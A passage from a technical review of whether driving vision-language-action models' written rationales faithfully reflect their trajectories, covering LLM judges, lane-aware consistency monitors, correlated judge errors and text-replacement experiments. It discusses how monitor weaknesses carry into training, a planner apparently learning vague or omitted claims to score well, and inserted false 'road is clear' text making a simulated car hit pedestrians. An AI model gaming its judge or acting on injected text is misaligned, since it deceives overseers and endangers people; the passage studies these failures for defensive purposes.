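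Much of the answer could be guessed from the questions, which named the camera that showed the object and gave its position in the picture. Most road users in such data are also just going ahead. GPT-3.5 graded the open answers using detailed instructions, but its marks gave no sign that GPT-4o had seen nothing. A rationale helps a judge guess in the same way, because a sentence such as "Slow down for the red light" is plausible at almost any junction.

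The largest Qwen2-VL model behaved differently from GPT-4o, with its accuracy falling from 60.0% to 23.5% when the images went black. Xie and colleagues also found that several models responded that they could not tell what was happening, but usually only when the question mentioned the fault in the image. A judge prompt should therefore ask whether the images are usable before it asks about the rationale.

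These models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. On DriveAnswer, Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark of paired questions, five models could abstain but still answered between 30% and 71% of the questions that lacked evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 50.7% of them.

Results were worst on questions about motion. With enough images, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly said how a road user was moving in 83% of cases. But it both answered correctly with enough images and abstained without them in only 1.1% of the pairs. It located all the relevant objects in 52% of the motion questions, so finding the right vehicle did not help it recognise that a single frame cannot show the vehicle's speed. A judge with this weakness would probably accept the rationale "the car ahead is slowing" from a still image.

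Training on such pairs helps a great deal. Afterward, Qwen3-VL-8B answered fewer than 2% of the questions that lacked evidence, and Gemma-4-12B fewer than 1%. But the training and test questions came from the same templates and collection of drives, so the models may have partly learned how this benchmark removes evidence.

None of these experiments tests judges directly, but they suggest a simple control. An engineer can leave the rationale unchanged, edit the traffic light in the scene from red to green, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Swapping in a random scene is less informative, since a rationale like "keep distance to the lead vehicle" may be true there too.

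### Five comparisons from image to trajectory

Foutter and colleagues trained their own judge, Pinocchio, after finding that better driving did not reliably come with better rationales. They ran two versions of Alpamayo 1.5, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. An annotator recorded whether the two rationales for each sample differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. If better reasoning caused the better driving, the driving gains should be concentrated in the samples where the rationale improved.

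Sideways error fell most reliably in those samples, but it also fell in samples where neither rationale fitted the scene and in some where the annotator preferred the older text. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which is fair because dividing 200 samples into several categories leaves some groups small.

Pinocchio works with a planner that writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre from a closed list, followed by 24 waypoints. It makes five separate comparisons instead of giving the whole text one verdict. To create training data for it, Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 records in equal parts from four sources:

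- reasoning that Google's Gemini had written for recorded drives
- the planner's own outputs before reinforcement learning
- records with one part swapped for the same part of another record
- records into which Gemini had inserted a subtle contradiction

Swapping in a fluent scene description from another drive is useful because the description's only error is that it doesn't match the image, so a judge has to look at the image to reject it.

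Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled every comparison as consistent or inconsistent, and four people labeled 100 of the records as a check. Foutter and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, to reproduce Gemini's labels. They report its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples.

| Comparison | Gemini agrees with the human majority | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against Gemini |
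|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 78 of 90 | 0.81 |
| Scene description and justification | 79 of 91 | 0.78 |
| Justification and stated manoeuvre | 90 of 95 | 0.94 |
| Stated manoeuvre and trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.88 |
| Justification and trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.90 |

Pinocchio's overall balanced accuracy is 0.87, but it is weakest on the two comparisons that depend most on the scene. The human totals are below 100 because Foutter and colleagues left out ties, which are presumably the hardest cases. Pinocchio's accuracy measures its agreement with Gemini, which makes mistakes. If the two models' errors are unrelated, Pinocchio should agree with the human majority about scene descriptions about 73% of the time ($0.81 \times 0.87 + 0.19 \times 0.13$).

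The formal definition and the labelling prompt also differ on the second comparison. The definition compares the justification with the scene description, but the prompt has Gemini compare it with the image and ignore the description. If both texts say the light is red when it is green, the justification passes under the definition, because the texts agree, but fails under the prompt. About a third of the contradictions Gemini inserted changed only the scene description, to make it conflict with the justification. Under the labelling prompt, those errors should show up in the first comparison instead, which may partly explain why accuracy is lowest on the second.

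Neither Gemini's instructions nor the four-question prompt treats an omission as an error, but they differ on uncertain claims. Gemini is told to accept a claim if the object is visible or "plausibly present", while the four-question judge must treat anything not clearly visible as absent. A claim about a faint cyclist 50 m ahead would probably pass Gemini's check and fail the four-question one. Neither prompt allows the answer "not checkable", even for claims where it would be right.

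### What the training gains mean

Foutter and colleagues used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If $c(u,v)$ is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to a pair being consistent, the reward is

$$r = -\mathrm{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \log c(u,v) + r_{\text{format}} .$$

The last term penalises badly formatted output. Because of the logarithms, one bad link sharply lowers the middle term. If all five probabilities are 0.9, that term is about −0.5, but if one of them drops to 0.01, it is about −5.0. The planner therefore cannot easily compensate for an invented traffic light by being consistent elsewhere.

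They trained the planner on American drives and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini judging the results:

| Reward | All five comparisons consistent | Image and scene description | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 48.0% | 6.12 m |
| Trajectory error only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 4.17 m |
| Untrained judge with a reference answer | 57.5% | 76.9% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio and trajectory error | 61.4% | 69.2% | 4.32 m |

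The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and each of the two rows above it. On American scenes, the gains were 2.4 and 17.4 points.

The gain over the untrained judge comes from the comparisons that involve the trajectory. That judge, a plain Qwen3-VL-4B, scored each output from 0 to 5 against a reference answer, and it produced more accurate scene descriptions than Pinocchio did. Access to the reference answer apparently helped, despite the risk of bias, because the reference described the scene as well as giving the correct manoeuvre. But Gemini both wrote the references and judged the results, which may have favoured this method. The method also needs a reference answer, which a car on the road doesn't have.

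Foutter and colleagues also report that the planner trained with Pinocchio succeeded 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5 in responding to hazards edited into images. Success required the text and trajectory to respond consistently. The planner succeeded in five of 66 scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo in three (4.6%). This difference is too small to support a claim about robustness.

### Why a perfect score does not prove faithfulness

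Suppose Pinocchio never made a mistake. Foutter and colleagues ask what a perfect score would then show. Let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if a later item $v$ fits an earlier item $u$, and 0 otherwise. The score for the whole output is the product over the five pairs,

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v) ,$$

which is 1 only if every pair is consistent. Their proposition is that a strictly faithful model always scores 1. In such a model, each stage depends only on the one before it. The proof reasons that each stage must therefore fit its predecessor, so every neighbouring pair passes. The justification and the trajectory are not neighbours, but the first can affect the second only through the stated manoeuvre, so the proof concludes that this pair passes as well.

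The weak step is inferring that an output fits its input because it was produced from that input. This inference fails when a model mistakes a poster for a stop sign. It can also fail between text and trajectory. A decoder that turns left whenever the text says "turn right" satisfies the equation in their definition, but its trajectory contradicts the text.

Foutter and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't show that the text influenced the car, because a model can score 1 on every scene while planning directly from the images. A low score from a reliable judge still shows that something is wrong with the output.

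### When both models miss the same pedestrian

A judge is most valuable when it catches what the driving model missed. Suppose each of them misses 5% of pedestrians, and the judge's prompt does ask about missing pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of cases. In general, if each has a miss rate $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the joint rate is

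$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) .$$

If the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a pedestrian is $0.0025 + 0.5 \times 0.0475$, or about 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent misses. The judge then misses 52.5% of the pedestrians that the driving model misses, so its overall detection rate of 95% is a poor measure of how well it catches the driving model's errors.

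A judge whose errors are independent of the driving model's can be a better safeguard than a more accurate judge whose errors are correlated with them. If the driving model misses 5% of pedestrians and an independent judge misses 20%, both would miss only 1%.

Some correlation between the two systems' errors is unavoidable. Suppose that 10% of pedestrians are in glare, where each system misses 40%, and that each misses only 1.1% of the rest, for an average miss rate of 5%. Even if the systems have nothing in common and their errors are independent within each group, both miss about 1.6% of pedestrians, and the correlation is about 0.29. Using the same cameras increases the correlation, because a dirty lens or a parked van hides the person from both models. Lidar or a camera mounted elsewhere would help, but a larger judge using the same image would not.

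The driving model and the judge may also make correlated errors if they share a base model, since both may inherit the same inability to pick out small or unusual figures. If they share training data in which annotators often skipped distant pedestrians, both may learn to ignore them. The rationale can also correlate their errors, because a judge that receives "the road is clear" before it processes the images may be more likely to miss people in them. Asking the judge to list the road users before it receives the rationale should reduce this effect.

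In the published systems, the judges often share origins with the models they judge. In *Deferred Exposure*, the trained models, the author of the scene-specific criteria and all the judges belong to the Qwen family. Pinocchio was trained on labels from Gemini, which also wrote the reasoning that the planner first trained on and scored the final results. A common origin does not show how strongly two systems' errors correlate, but engineers can measure this by running both systems on the same labeled scenes. If each system missed 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, they would share two or three misses if their errors were independent, and about 26 if the correlation were 0.5.

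### After a judge has served as a reward

Training a model to satisfy a judge makes that judge's later approval less informative. Suppose 40 of 100 rationales contain an error, and the judge detects 32 of them. In the best case, training fixes all 32 and introduces no new errors. The model is then much better, but the judge cannot detect any of the eight remaining errors, so any alarm it raises on this kind of scene from then on is false.

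The outcome can be worse, because training rewards anything that raises the score. Gemini is told to treat a vague justification as consistent with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about motion. "Proceed with caution" would therefore be less likely to lower the planner's score than "brake to a stop". Mentioning fewer objects also leaves fewer claims that could be wrong, and neither the four-question judge nor Pinocchio penalises the omission. A model could learn to stop mentioning pedestrians it is unsure about. Foutter and colleagues do not report whether their planner's texts became shorter or vaguer.

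They do see one indication that a judge's weaknesses carry over to the planner. Pinocchio was least accurate on the two comparisons involving the scene, and on those two its planner did worse than the planner trained with the untrained judge. Gemini's final scores are also weak evidence of improvement, because Pinocchio learned to predict Gemini's verdicts and the planner learned to score well with Pinocchio. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of invented road sign, training can reward the planner for mentioning such signs, and they will also raise its final score.

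A fairer test would keep some evidence out of training. The four people who labeled 100 records before training could label 100 outputs from each finished planner, without knowing which reward it was trained with. A judge from another developer, with different training labels and preferably lidar data, could then check a much larger sample.

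## Does the trajectory do what the rationale says?

A check of text-trajectory agreement needs only a few lines of code when the rationale states a change of speed. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang and colleagues use a fixed rule that sorts any trajectory into one of four classes. If $v_0$ is the current speed and $v_{\text{end}}$ the mean speed over the last half second of a three-second plan, both in m/s, the first case that applies gives the class:

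$$\Phi(a) = \begin{cases} \text{stop} & v_{\text{end}} < 0.5 \\ \text{slow} & v_{\text{end}} - v_0 < -1 \\ \text{accelerate} & v_{\text{end}} - v_0 > 1 \\ \text{keep speed} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the running example, the planned trajectory brakes at 1.5 m/s², from 15 m/s to 10.9 m/s. The rule returns "slow", which agrees with the rationale "slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light". The light is actually green, but the calculation does not use its colour, so the result would be the same if it were red.

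| Rationale | Planned braking | Class | Agreement? | Text true of the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light" | 1.5 m/s² | Slow | Yes | No |
| "Slow down for the pedestrian" | 1.5 m/s² | Slow | Yes | Yes |
| "Slow down for the lead vehicle" | 0.18 m/s² | Keep speed | No | Yes |
| "Carry on, the light is green" | None | Keep speed | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying because the car hits the pedestrian stepping off the kerb, even though the text is true and the trajectory matches it. The third row is a mismatch because the rule ignores speed changes of less than 1 m/s. Braking at 0.18 m/s² is enough to match the lead vehicle's speed, but it slows the car by only about 0.5 m/s in three seconds.

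### Why a curve can look like a lane change

Steering is harder to check because "change lane left" describes a movement relative to the road, while a trajectory is a list of points measured from the car's current position and heading. On a curve with a radius of 200 m, a car that stays in its lane at 15 m/s for 6.4 seconds ends up about 23 m to the side of its original heading. A checker without a map could easily misclassify that as a turn or several lane changes.

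Yu and colleagues give an example in which the trajectory goes right relative to the car's initial heading but left relative to the lane. Alpamayo 1.5 output "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The lane bent to the right, and the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the initial heading. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, which is a nudge to the left.

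*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 ended on its stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. However, the paper determines the side from the trajectory's endpoint without accounting for the road's shape, so curves in the road may explain some of the mismatches.

Wording is also a problem because "move over", "merge right" and "position for the upcoming turn" could all describe the same manoeuvre, and no list of phrases will include every variant.

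### Three monitors

Yu and colleagues built three monitors, each given more information than the last, and tested them on the 100 Alpamayo 1.5 rationales that their annotators had judged reliable. The annotators found that the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26 cases.

The first monitor converts the rationale and the trajectory into sequences of standard actions, using a dictionary of 200 phrases for the rationale and thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature for the trajectory. It raises an alarm unless every stated action appears in the trajectory in the right order. The second monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model. The judge receives the rationale and the position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration at one trajectory point every 0.8 seconds. It scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

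The third, lane-aware monitor adds measurements relative to the road. It takes a detailed map, lists the routes the car could follow from its current position, and picks the one closest to the trajectory:

$$\text{route} = \arg\min_{j} \sum_{k} e_{k,j}^2 ,$$

where $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance of point $k$ from the centre of route $j$. The judge then also receives the car's offset from that centre at each point, and the change of heading of both the trajectory and the route. One weakness of this method is that the trajectory determines the route. At a fork, a car that takes the wrong branch will appear well centred in its lane, and the judge has to notice the error from the heading instead.

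Label matching did badly. It caught 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms, for a precision of 0.41, a recall of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.38. A monitor that raised an alarm every time would have had an F1 of 0.41. The judges did better, especially with the lane measurements:

| Judge | Precision, raw points | Recall | F1 | Precision, lane-aware | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
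| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Qwen3.5-4B is a small open model, and Jev is a decision model that outputs a probability for each score instead of generating text. Even these two beat Claude Opus 5.5 when they had lane measurements and it had only raw points, so better evidence mattered more than a better judge.

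Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. With Opus as the judge, they fell from 15 to 4 of the 74 consistent pairs. Across the four judges, the lane-aware monitor removed false alarms on 21 different pairs, and in 16 of these the two measurements of the car's sideways movement differed by at least a metre. The scoring instructions and worked examples also changed between the two monitors, so the lane measurements may not explain all of the improvement.

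Opus caught 21 of 26 mismatches, but with such a small sample, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 91%. All the pairs come from one driving model in one simulator.

### Rewarding agreement in training

Developers also use label matching in training, so its poor result matters beyond monitoring. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward of 1 if the text and trajectory match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The reward is also 0 if the parser cannot extract a recognised decision from the text. Yu and colleagues modelled their label-matching monitor on this description, and the monitor accepted 17 of 26 real mismatches. NVIDIA's own parser may be better, but a reward with that error rate would often reinforce contradictions between text and trajectory.

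Models that state their manoeuvre as a standard label avoid the parsing problem. *DriveMA* (2026) reports that a consistency reward raised agreement between label and trajectory from 88.5% to 98.8%. The paper measured agreement with the same formula it used for the reward, so the result can't reveal mismatches that the formula doesn't detect.

### "Keep distance" and other loose instructions

Some of the remaining false alarms came from judges interpreting the text too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the nearly stationary car was moving at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s. It rejected a "nudge" because the car moved about 3 m sideways, although it never left its lane.

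"Keep distance" is harder to check because it depends on what the lead vehicle did, and none of the monitors receives the lead vehicle's position. Qwen3.5-4B raised an alarm when a car with this rationale sped up from 9.26 to 10.21 m/s, although the annotators considered the case consistent and safe.

A tracker would make this easy to check. In the running example, the lead vehicle is 25 m ahead, moving at 12 m/s. On the planned trajectory, the gap shrinks to 22 m after two seconds and then grows. If the car instead held a steady 15 m/s, the gap would shrink to less than 6 m after 6.4 seconds, a danger that the car's own speed would not reveal.

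Such loose rationales are common. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Alpamayo's output for 1,181 clips and found only 258 distinct rationales. Alpamayo gave the same rationale, about keeping distance to the vehicle directly ahead, for 245 clips, in which the distance it planned to travel ranged from 10.1 to 208 m. Both extremes could be right, one in a traffic jam and the other on a motorway. But a rationale that fits both can hardly contradict any trajectory, so a trajectory's agreement with it is weak evidence that the rationale is faithful.

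Feng and colleagues also gave the rationales alone to a language model, which predicted whether each planned trajectory would come to rest within 6.4 seconds. It was right for 84.3% of the clips, while always predicting "no stop" would have been right for 75.5%. The rationales did carry some information about stopping, since 63.6% of the trajectories with a predicted stop came to rest, compared with 5.8% of the others. Still, 36.9% of the clips had a rationale that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The study's main experiments show that small changes to the camera images can turn a safe trajectory into a collision without changing a word of the rationale, so an unchanged rationale does not guarantee a safe action.

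### Are contradictory trajectories dangerous?

A mismatch is often harmless. If the text says "change lane" and the car stays where it is, usually nothing happens. Yu and colleagues therefore also had annotators judge whether each trajectory would create a hazard, regardless of the text:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory contradicts the rationale | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Trajectory carries it out | 2 | 72 | 3% |

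The difference is large, though it is based on nine unsafe trajectories. With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven that contradicted their rationale. It missed the other two because they did what their rationale said, and a monitor of this kind should not flag those. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe trajectories, depending on the judge.

To get more dangerous cases, Yu and colleagues ran the model in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and kept 15 pairs with a reliable rationale and an unsafe trajectory. Five of these trajectories carried out the stated manoeuvre. The lane-aware monitor raised an alarm on 7 to 10 of the 15, and the monitor with raw points on 7 to 9. The advantage of lane measurements may be smaller in dangerous scenes, although 15 cases are too few to be sure. The labels were also less certain here, with a second annotator agreeing on consistency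 in 14 of 18 cases.

These figures exclude pairs whose rationales the annotators had rejected as unreliable, because agreement with a false or unsafe rationale is hard to interpret. The excluded pairs contain eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full benchmark of 150 pairs. A car has no annotators to remove unreliable rationales, and Yu and colleagues say that a deployed system would need to screen the rationales first.

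If only a score of 1 raises an alarm, the lane-aware monitor's precision rises to between 0.77 and 0.88, but it catches just 27% to 42% of the mismatches. Requiring two alarms in a row has a similar effect. With Qwen3.5-4B, it raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 and lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60 on the 92 pairs with enough history.

### Training the trajectory to follow the decision

Zhang and colleagues try to prevent mismatches instead of detecting them. They start from MindDrive, a model that outputs one of seven speed decisions and uses it to select one of seven candidate trajectories. The selection has little effect because all seven candidates belong to the same class under the fixed rule on 86% of the frames they examined.

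Ordinary training data cannot fix this, and Zhang and colleagues give a short proof. In a recorded drive, each scene $x$ comes with one expert trajectory, and therefore with one decision $c^{e}(x)$. Take any planner $P(x,c)$ that receives a scene and a decision, and define a second planner that ignores the decision:

$$P'(x,c) = P(x, c^{e}(x)) .$$

The two planners produce the same output on every training example, so they have the same training error, and training does not favour the one that uses the decision.

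*Commit2Drive* therefore adds alternatives. For each recorded scene, software keeps the expert's path but varies the speed to create four versions, in which the car stops, slows, keeps its speed or accelerates. It discards versions that would hit other traffic or break a rule at a red light or stop sign. This leaves an average of 2.67 permitted decisions per frame, and the planner has to learn a different trajectory for each. When driving, the model first outputs a decision with a target value, such as slowing to 4 m/s. A lookup table converts this into a numerical code, and the planner generates the trajectory from that code and its representation of the scene.

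Zhang and colleagues also changed the training labels. MindDrive's original labels matched what the expert driver did over the next three seconds in only 40.0% of frames, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would contradict the expert's driving most of the time. They generate the new labels by applying their fixed rule to the expert's trajectory, so the label and the motion match by construction.

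They then had Qwen3-VL review samples from both sets without telling it which set each sample came from. It found a contradiction with the car's motion in 62.5% of the old labels and 26.7% of the new ones. Since the new labels follow from the motion by definition, most of the contradictions it found in them are probably its own errors. A general model used to check explanations against trajectories might well raise false alarms at a similar rate.

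### Agreement with the plan and with the drive

In closed-loop simulation, MindDrive's stated decision differed from its planned trajectory in 83.5% of frames, compared with 1.8% for *Commit2Drive*. MindDrive's figure covers 219 routes and *Commit2Drive*'s only ten, but the contrast holds when both are measured on those ten. The table also includes SimLingo, which comments on its own driving. The chance-corrected columns divide the disagreement rate by the rate expected if the stated decision and the trajectory were unrelated, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance.

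| Model, same ten routes | Differs from the planned trajectory | Chance-corrected | Differs from the motion driven | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 0.96 | 80.2% | 0.97 |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 0.77 | 19.4% | 0.36 |
| *Commit2Drive* | 1.8% | 0.03 | 52.4% | 0.82 |

The figure for MindDrive may somewhat overstate the disagreement. By far the most common conflict was a decision to maintain a slow, moderate or fast speed while the plan accelerated. "Maintain a moderate speed" can plausibly describe a car still getting up to that speed, but the comparison counts it as a contradiction. A coarser test, based only on whether the car yields, reduces the disagreement to 19.8% over all routes. Even so, the chance-corrected value is 0.84, so the text and the plan agree only slightly more often than unrelated decisions would.

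The 1.8% also needs qualifying. The same fixed rule guided the training and measured the result, and it covers only speed, because the navigation command determines the path. The commitment states a manoeuvre and a number but gives no reason, such as a traffic light, that could be false. Within those limits, the method works, and the alternative trajectories are its most important part. In an ablation, leaving them out raised the disagreement from 2.0% to 25.0%.

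The 52.4% figure is more troubling. *Commit2Drive* replans at every step, so the motion over the next few seconds comes from many successive plans. The model can commit to slowing down, plan accordingly, and commit to something else a moment later. Each statement matches its own plan, but together they are a poor guide to what the car does. The chance-corrected value is 0.82, so a passenger who reads "slow down" learns rather little about the next 2.5 seconds. SimLingo shows the opposite pattern, with commentary that describes the actual drive much better than it describes the plan made at the same moment.

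This also limits what an accident investigator can conclude from a recorded rationale. Even if the rationale agrees perfectly with the trajectory stored beside it, the car may never have driven that trajectory, so the investigator would also need to compare the text with the car's recorded motion.

### Which output should change?

A mismatch between the text and the trajectory doesn't show which one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues used the expert's motion in recorded drives as a reference and found that MindDrive's stated decision was wrong in 71% of conflicts and its trajectory in 13%. In the evaluation by Yu and colleagues, annotators had already removed the unreliable rationales, so a mismatch usually indicated an error in the trajectory. An alarm from the same monitor could therefore mean that the text needs correcting in one model and the trajectory in another.

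This matters for any system that resolves the conflict automatically. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one for simulated robot arms. The robot's model writes a short plan, such as picking up the soup, and generates ten candidate action sequences. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. On new combinations of familiar tasks, using ten candidates instead of one raised the success rate by up to 15%. The method fails if GPT-4o misjudges the image or if none of the candidates is good, and outside simulation it needs a learned model of the world to predict outcomes.

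A driving version would be fairly easy to build. Alpamayo's decoder can already generate several trajectories, and a lane-aware monitor could pick the one that best fits the text. But Wu and colleagues assume that the text is usually right. On familiar tasks, their written plans were always correct for one of the training sets, and most failures came from the actions.

Driving models don't meet that condition. Suppose the model in the running example outputs "carry on, the light is green", but nine of its ten candidate trajectories brake for the pedestrian. Choosing the trajectory that matches the text would mean choosing the only one that hits the pedestrian.

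## Does an accurate rationale show why the car acted?

A driving model can output a true rationale and a matching trajectory without either affecting the other. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that both may come from the same visual features. If the model in the running example output "slow down for the pedestrian" and braked, the image of the pedestrian could have caused both. Comparing the text with the road or the trajectory cannot rule this out, and neither can a perfect score from a judge like Pinocchio.

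Replacing the rationale's text and rerunning the decoder can show whether the text influences the trajectory, as long as the images, motion history and random seed stay fixed. If the trajectory changes, the text has some influence, but the tester still has to find out whether its meaning matters, because even a harmless rewording can change a neural network's output. If the trajectory stays the same, the text had no visible influence in that scene, though a large obstacle in the images may have masked an influence that would appear in other scenes.

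### Replacing the rationale

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran this test on ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. For Alpamayo, they replaced the rationale with new text and had the language model process it one token at a time, as if the model had generated it. The decoder then worked from the original images and an internal state that reflected the new text. For ORION, they replaced the answers to all three of its questions.

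To check whether the replacement procedure itself disturbed the models, the researchers re-inserted each model's own text. Alpamayo's trajectory did not change, and ORION's shifted by less than 2 mm over three seconds, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor. Any larger shift must therefore come from the new text.

Before the intervention, ORION looked more faithful than Alpamayo 1.5. To measure text-trajectory agreement, Nguyen and colleagues translated each text and the controller's next target speed into sets of acceptable speed changes (accelerate, hold speed or slow down), and counted a match if the two sets overlapped. ORION's agreement was between 74% and 100% in every scenario and at every distance. Alpamayo 1.5's fell to 13% when it was 10 to 20 m from a car blocking its lane, and to 47% within 10 m of a crossing pedestrian.

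Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low figures to timing. Alpamayo brakes early and is soon crawling, while its text still calls for braking. The measure may also lower the figures. Above walking pace, a change of speed has to exceed 10% to count clearly as accelerating or slowing. If the controller's target is for the next tenth of a second, a car at 3 m/s would have to brake at more than 3 m/s² to pass that threshold, which is fairly hard braking. Between 2 and 4 m/s, Alpamayo 1.5's action counted as holding speed in 2,124 of 2,125 cases, regardless of the text. It's hard to believe that the model so rarely sped up or slowed down in that range.

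### ORION and the word "depicts"

The intervention reversed the ranking. The table shows how much each replacement text changed the distance ORION planned to travel in three seconds on an empty city street with a green light.

| Replacement text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| A text ORION had generated once while braking | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
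| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |
| "depicts", three times in each answer | +0.23 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane 10 m ahead, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light ahead is red, so stop | +0.22 m |

ORION's trajectory depends on the text, but apparently not on its meaning. The text in the first row was a recommendation to keep speed and follow the lane, yet it slowed the car, and shuffling its words did not weaken the effect. A warning about a pedestrian made the car go faster. When Nguyen and colleagues let ORION drive with that warning inserted at every step, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s.

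Length may explain some of this, since the warnings were much shorter than the text in the first row and had about the same effect as three repetitions of "depicts". A string of one repeated word is nothing like ORION's training data, so odd behaviour in response to it would not prove much. The warnings are better evidence because they imitated the format of ORION's own answers and still moved the trajectory in the wrong direction.

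So ORION's stated intentions agree with its actions because both respond to the same images. The agreement helps predict what the car will do, but it doesn't show that the car acted for the stated reason.

### Alpamayo 1.5 brakes for a pedestrian who is not there

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the same empty street, the rationale "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 35 cm on average. A rationale about a stationary car shortened it by 39 cm, and one about a clear road lengthened it by 8 cm. The pattern was the same on a suburban road.

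These shifts are small for a text that calls for a stop. Braking at 0.17 m/s² would put the car 35 cm behind after two seconds. But when Nguyen and colleagues inserted the text at every step and let the car drive, the effects accumulated. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 15 m behind its normal position with the imaginary pedestrian and 20 m behind with the imaginary car. The clear-road text could also get the car moving, and with it Alpamayo 1.5 finished every run on the suburban road where it had got stuck with its own rationales.

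The older Alpamayo-R1 reacted in the same directions, but the two stopping texts shortened its planned distance by only 4 and 7 cm. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning used to make Alpamayo 1.5's text and actions agree. This is plausible, but the newer model also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

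### Text that steers the car passes on its errors

If a rationale influences the trajectory, a wrong rationale can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

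They conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle is inconspicuous, but not when it takes up most of the view. Four trials per condition are enough to show a difference between pedestrians and cars, but not between the pedestrian's two positions. The danger is greatest with a small figure at the kerb, because it is easy to miss and the rationale is therefore most likely to be wrong.

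ORION's driving is fairly safe from false warnings and reassurances in its own text, but that text does not explain the driving. Alpamayo 1.5's text is more likely to explain its driving because it influences the decoder more, but this also means that false statements can distort the decoder's output. Nguyen and colleagues suggest either catching false statements before they reach the decoder or limiting how much the text can change safety-critical actions. Limiting the text's influence would also make the rationale less faithful in the situations where people most want an explanation.

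Because CARLA's images were unfamiliar to the Alpamayo models, the text probably had more influence than it would on a real street. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper bounds.

### Edits, paraphrases and blank cameras

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea, repeats the experiment with recordings of real drives. The October 2026 paper covers AutoVLA, ORION and both Alpamayo models. Its control for wording is a paraphrase. If $d_T$ is the distance (as an ADE) between the original trajectory and the one produced after edit $T$, the effect of the edit is

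$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}} .$$

A model that reacts equally to every change of wording would score zero. Manalu and colleagues then compare the result with the shift caused by blanking the cameras, which gives each model its own scale. The table lists the average effects in metres. ORION's results come from nuScenes images, and the rest come from NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives.

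| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| *For scale: blank the cameras* | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

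AutoVLA and ORION react mostly to whether any text is present. This supports the simulator finding that ORION ignores the text's meaning, but the test was weak because the last three edits changed ORION's justification and not its recommended action. A planner that followed only the recommendation would also have appeared to ignore the text.

Only Alpamayo 1.5 reacts substantially to all three changes of meaning. The largest effect was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak.

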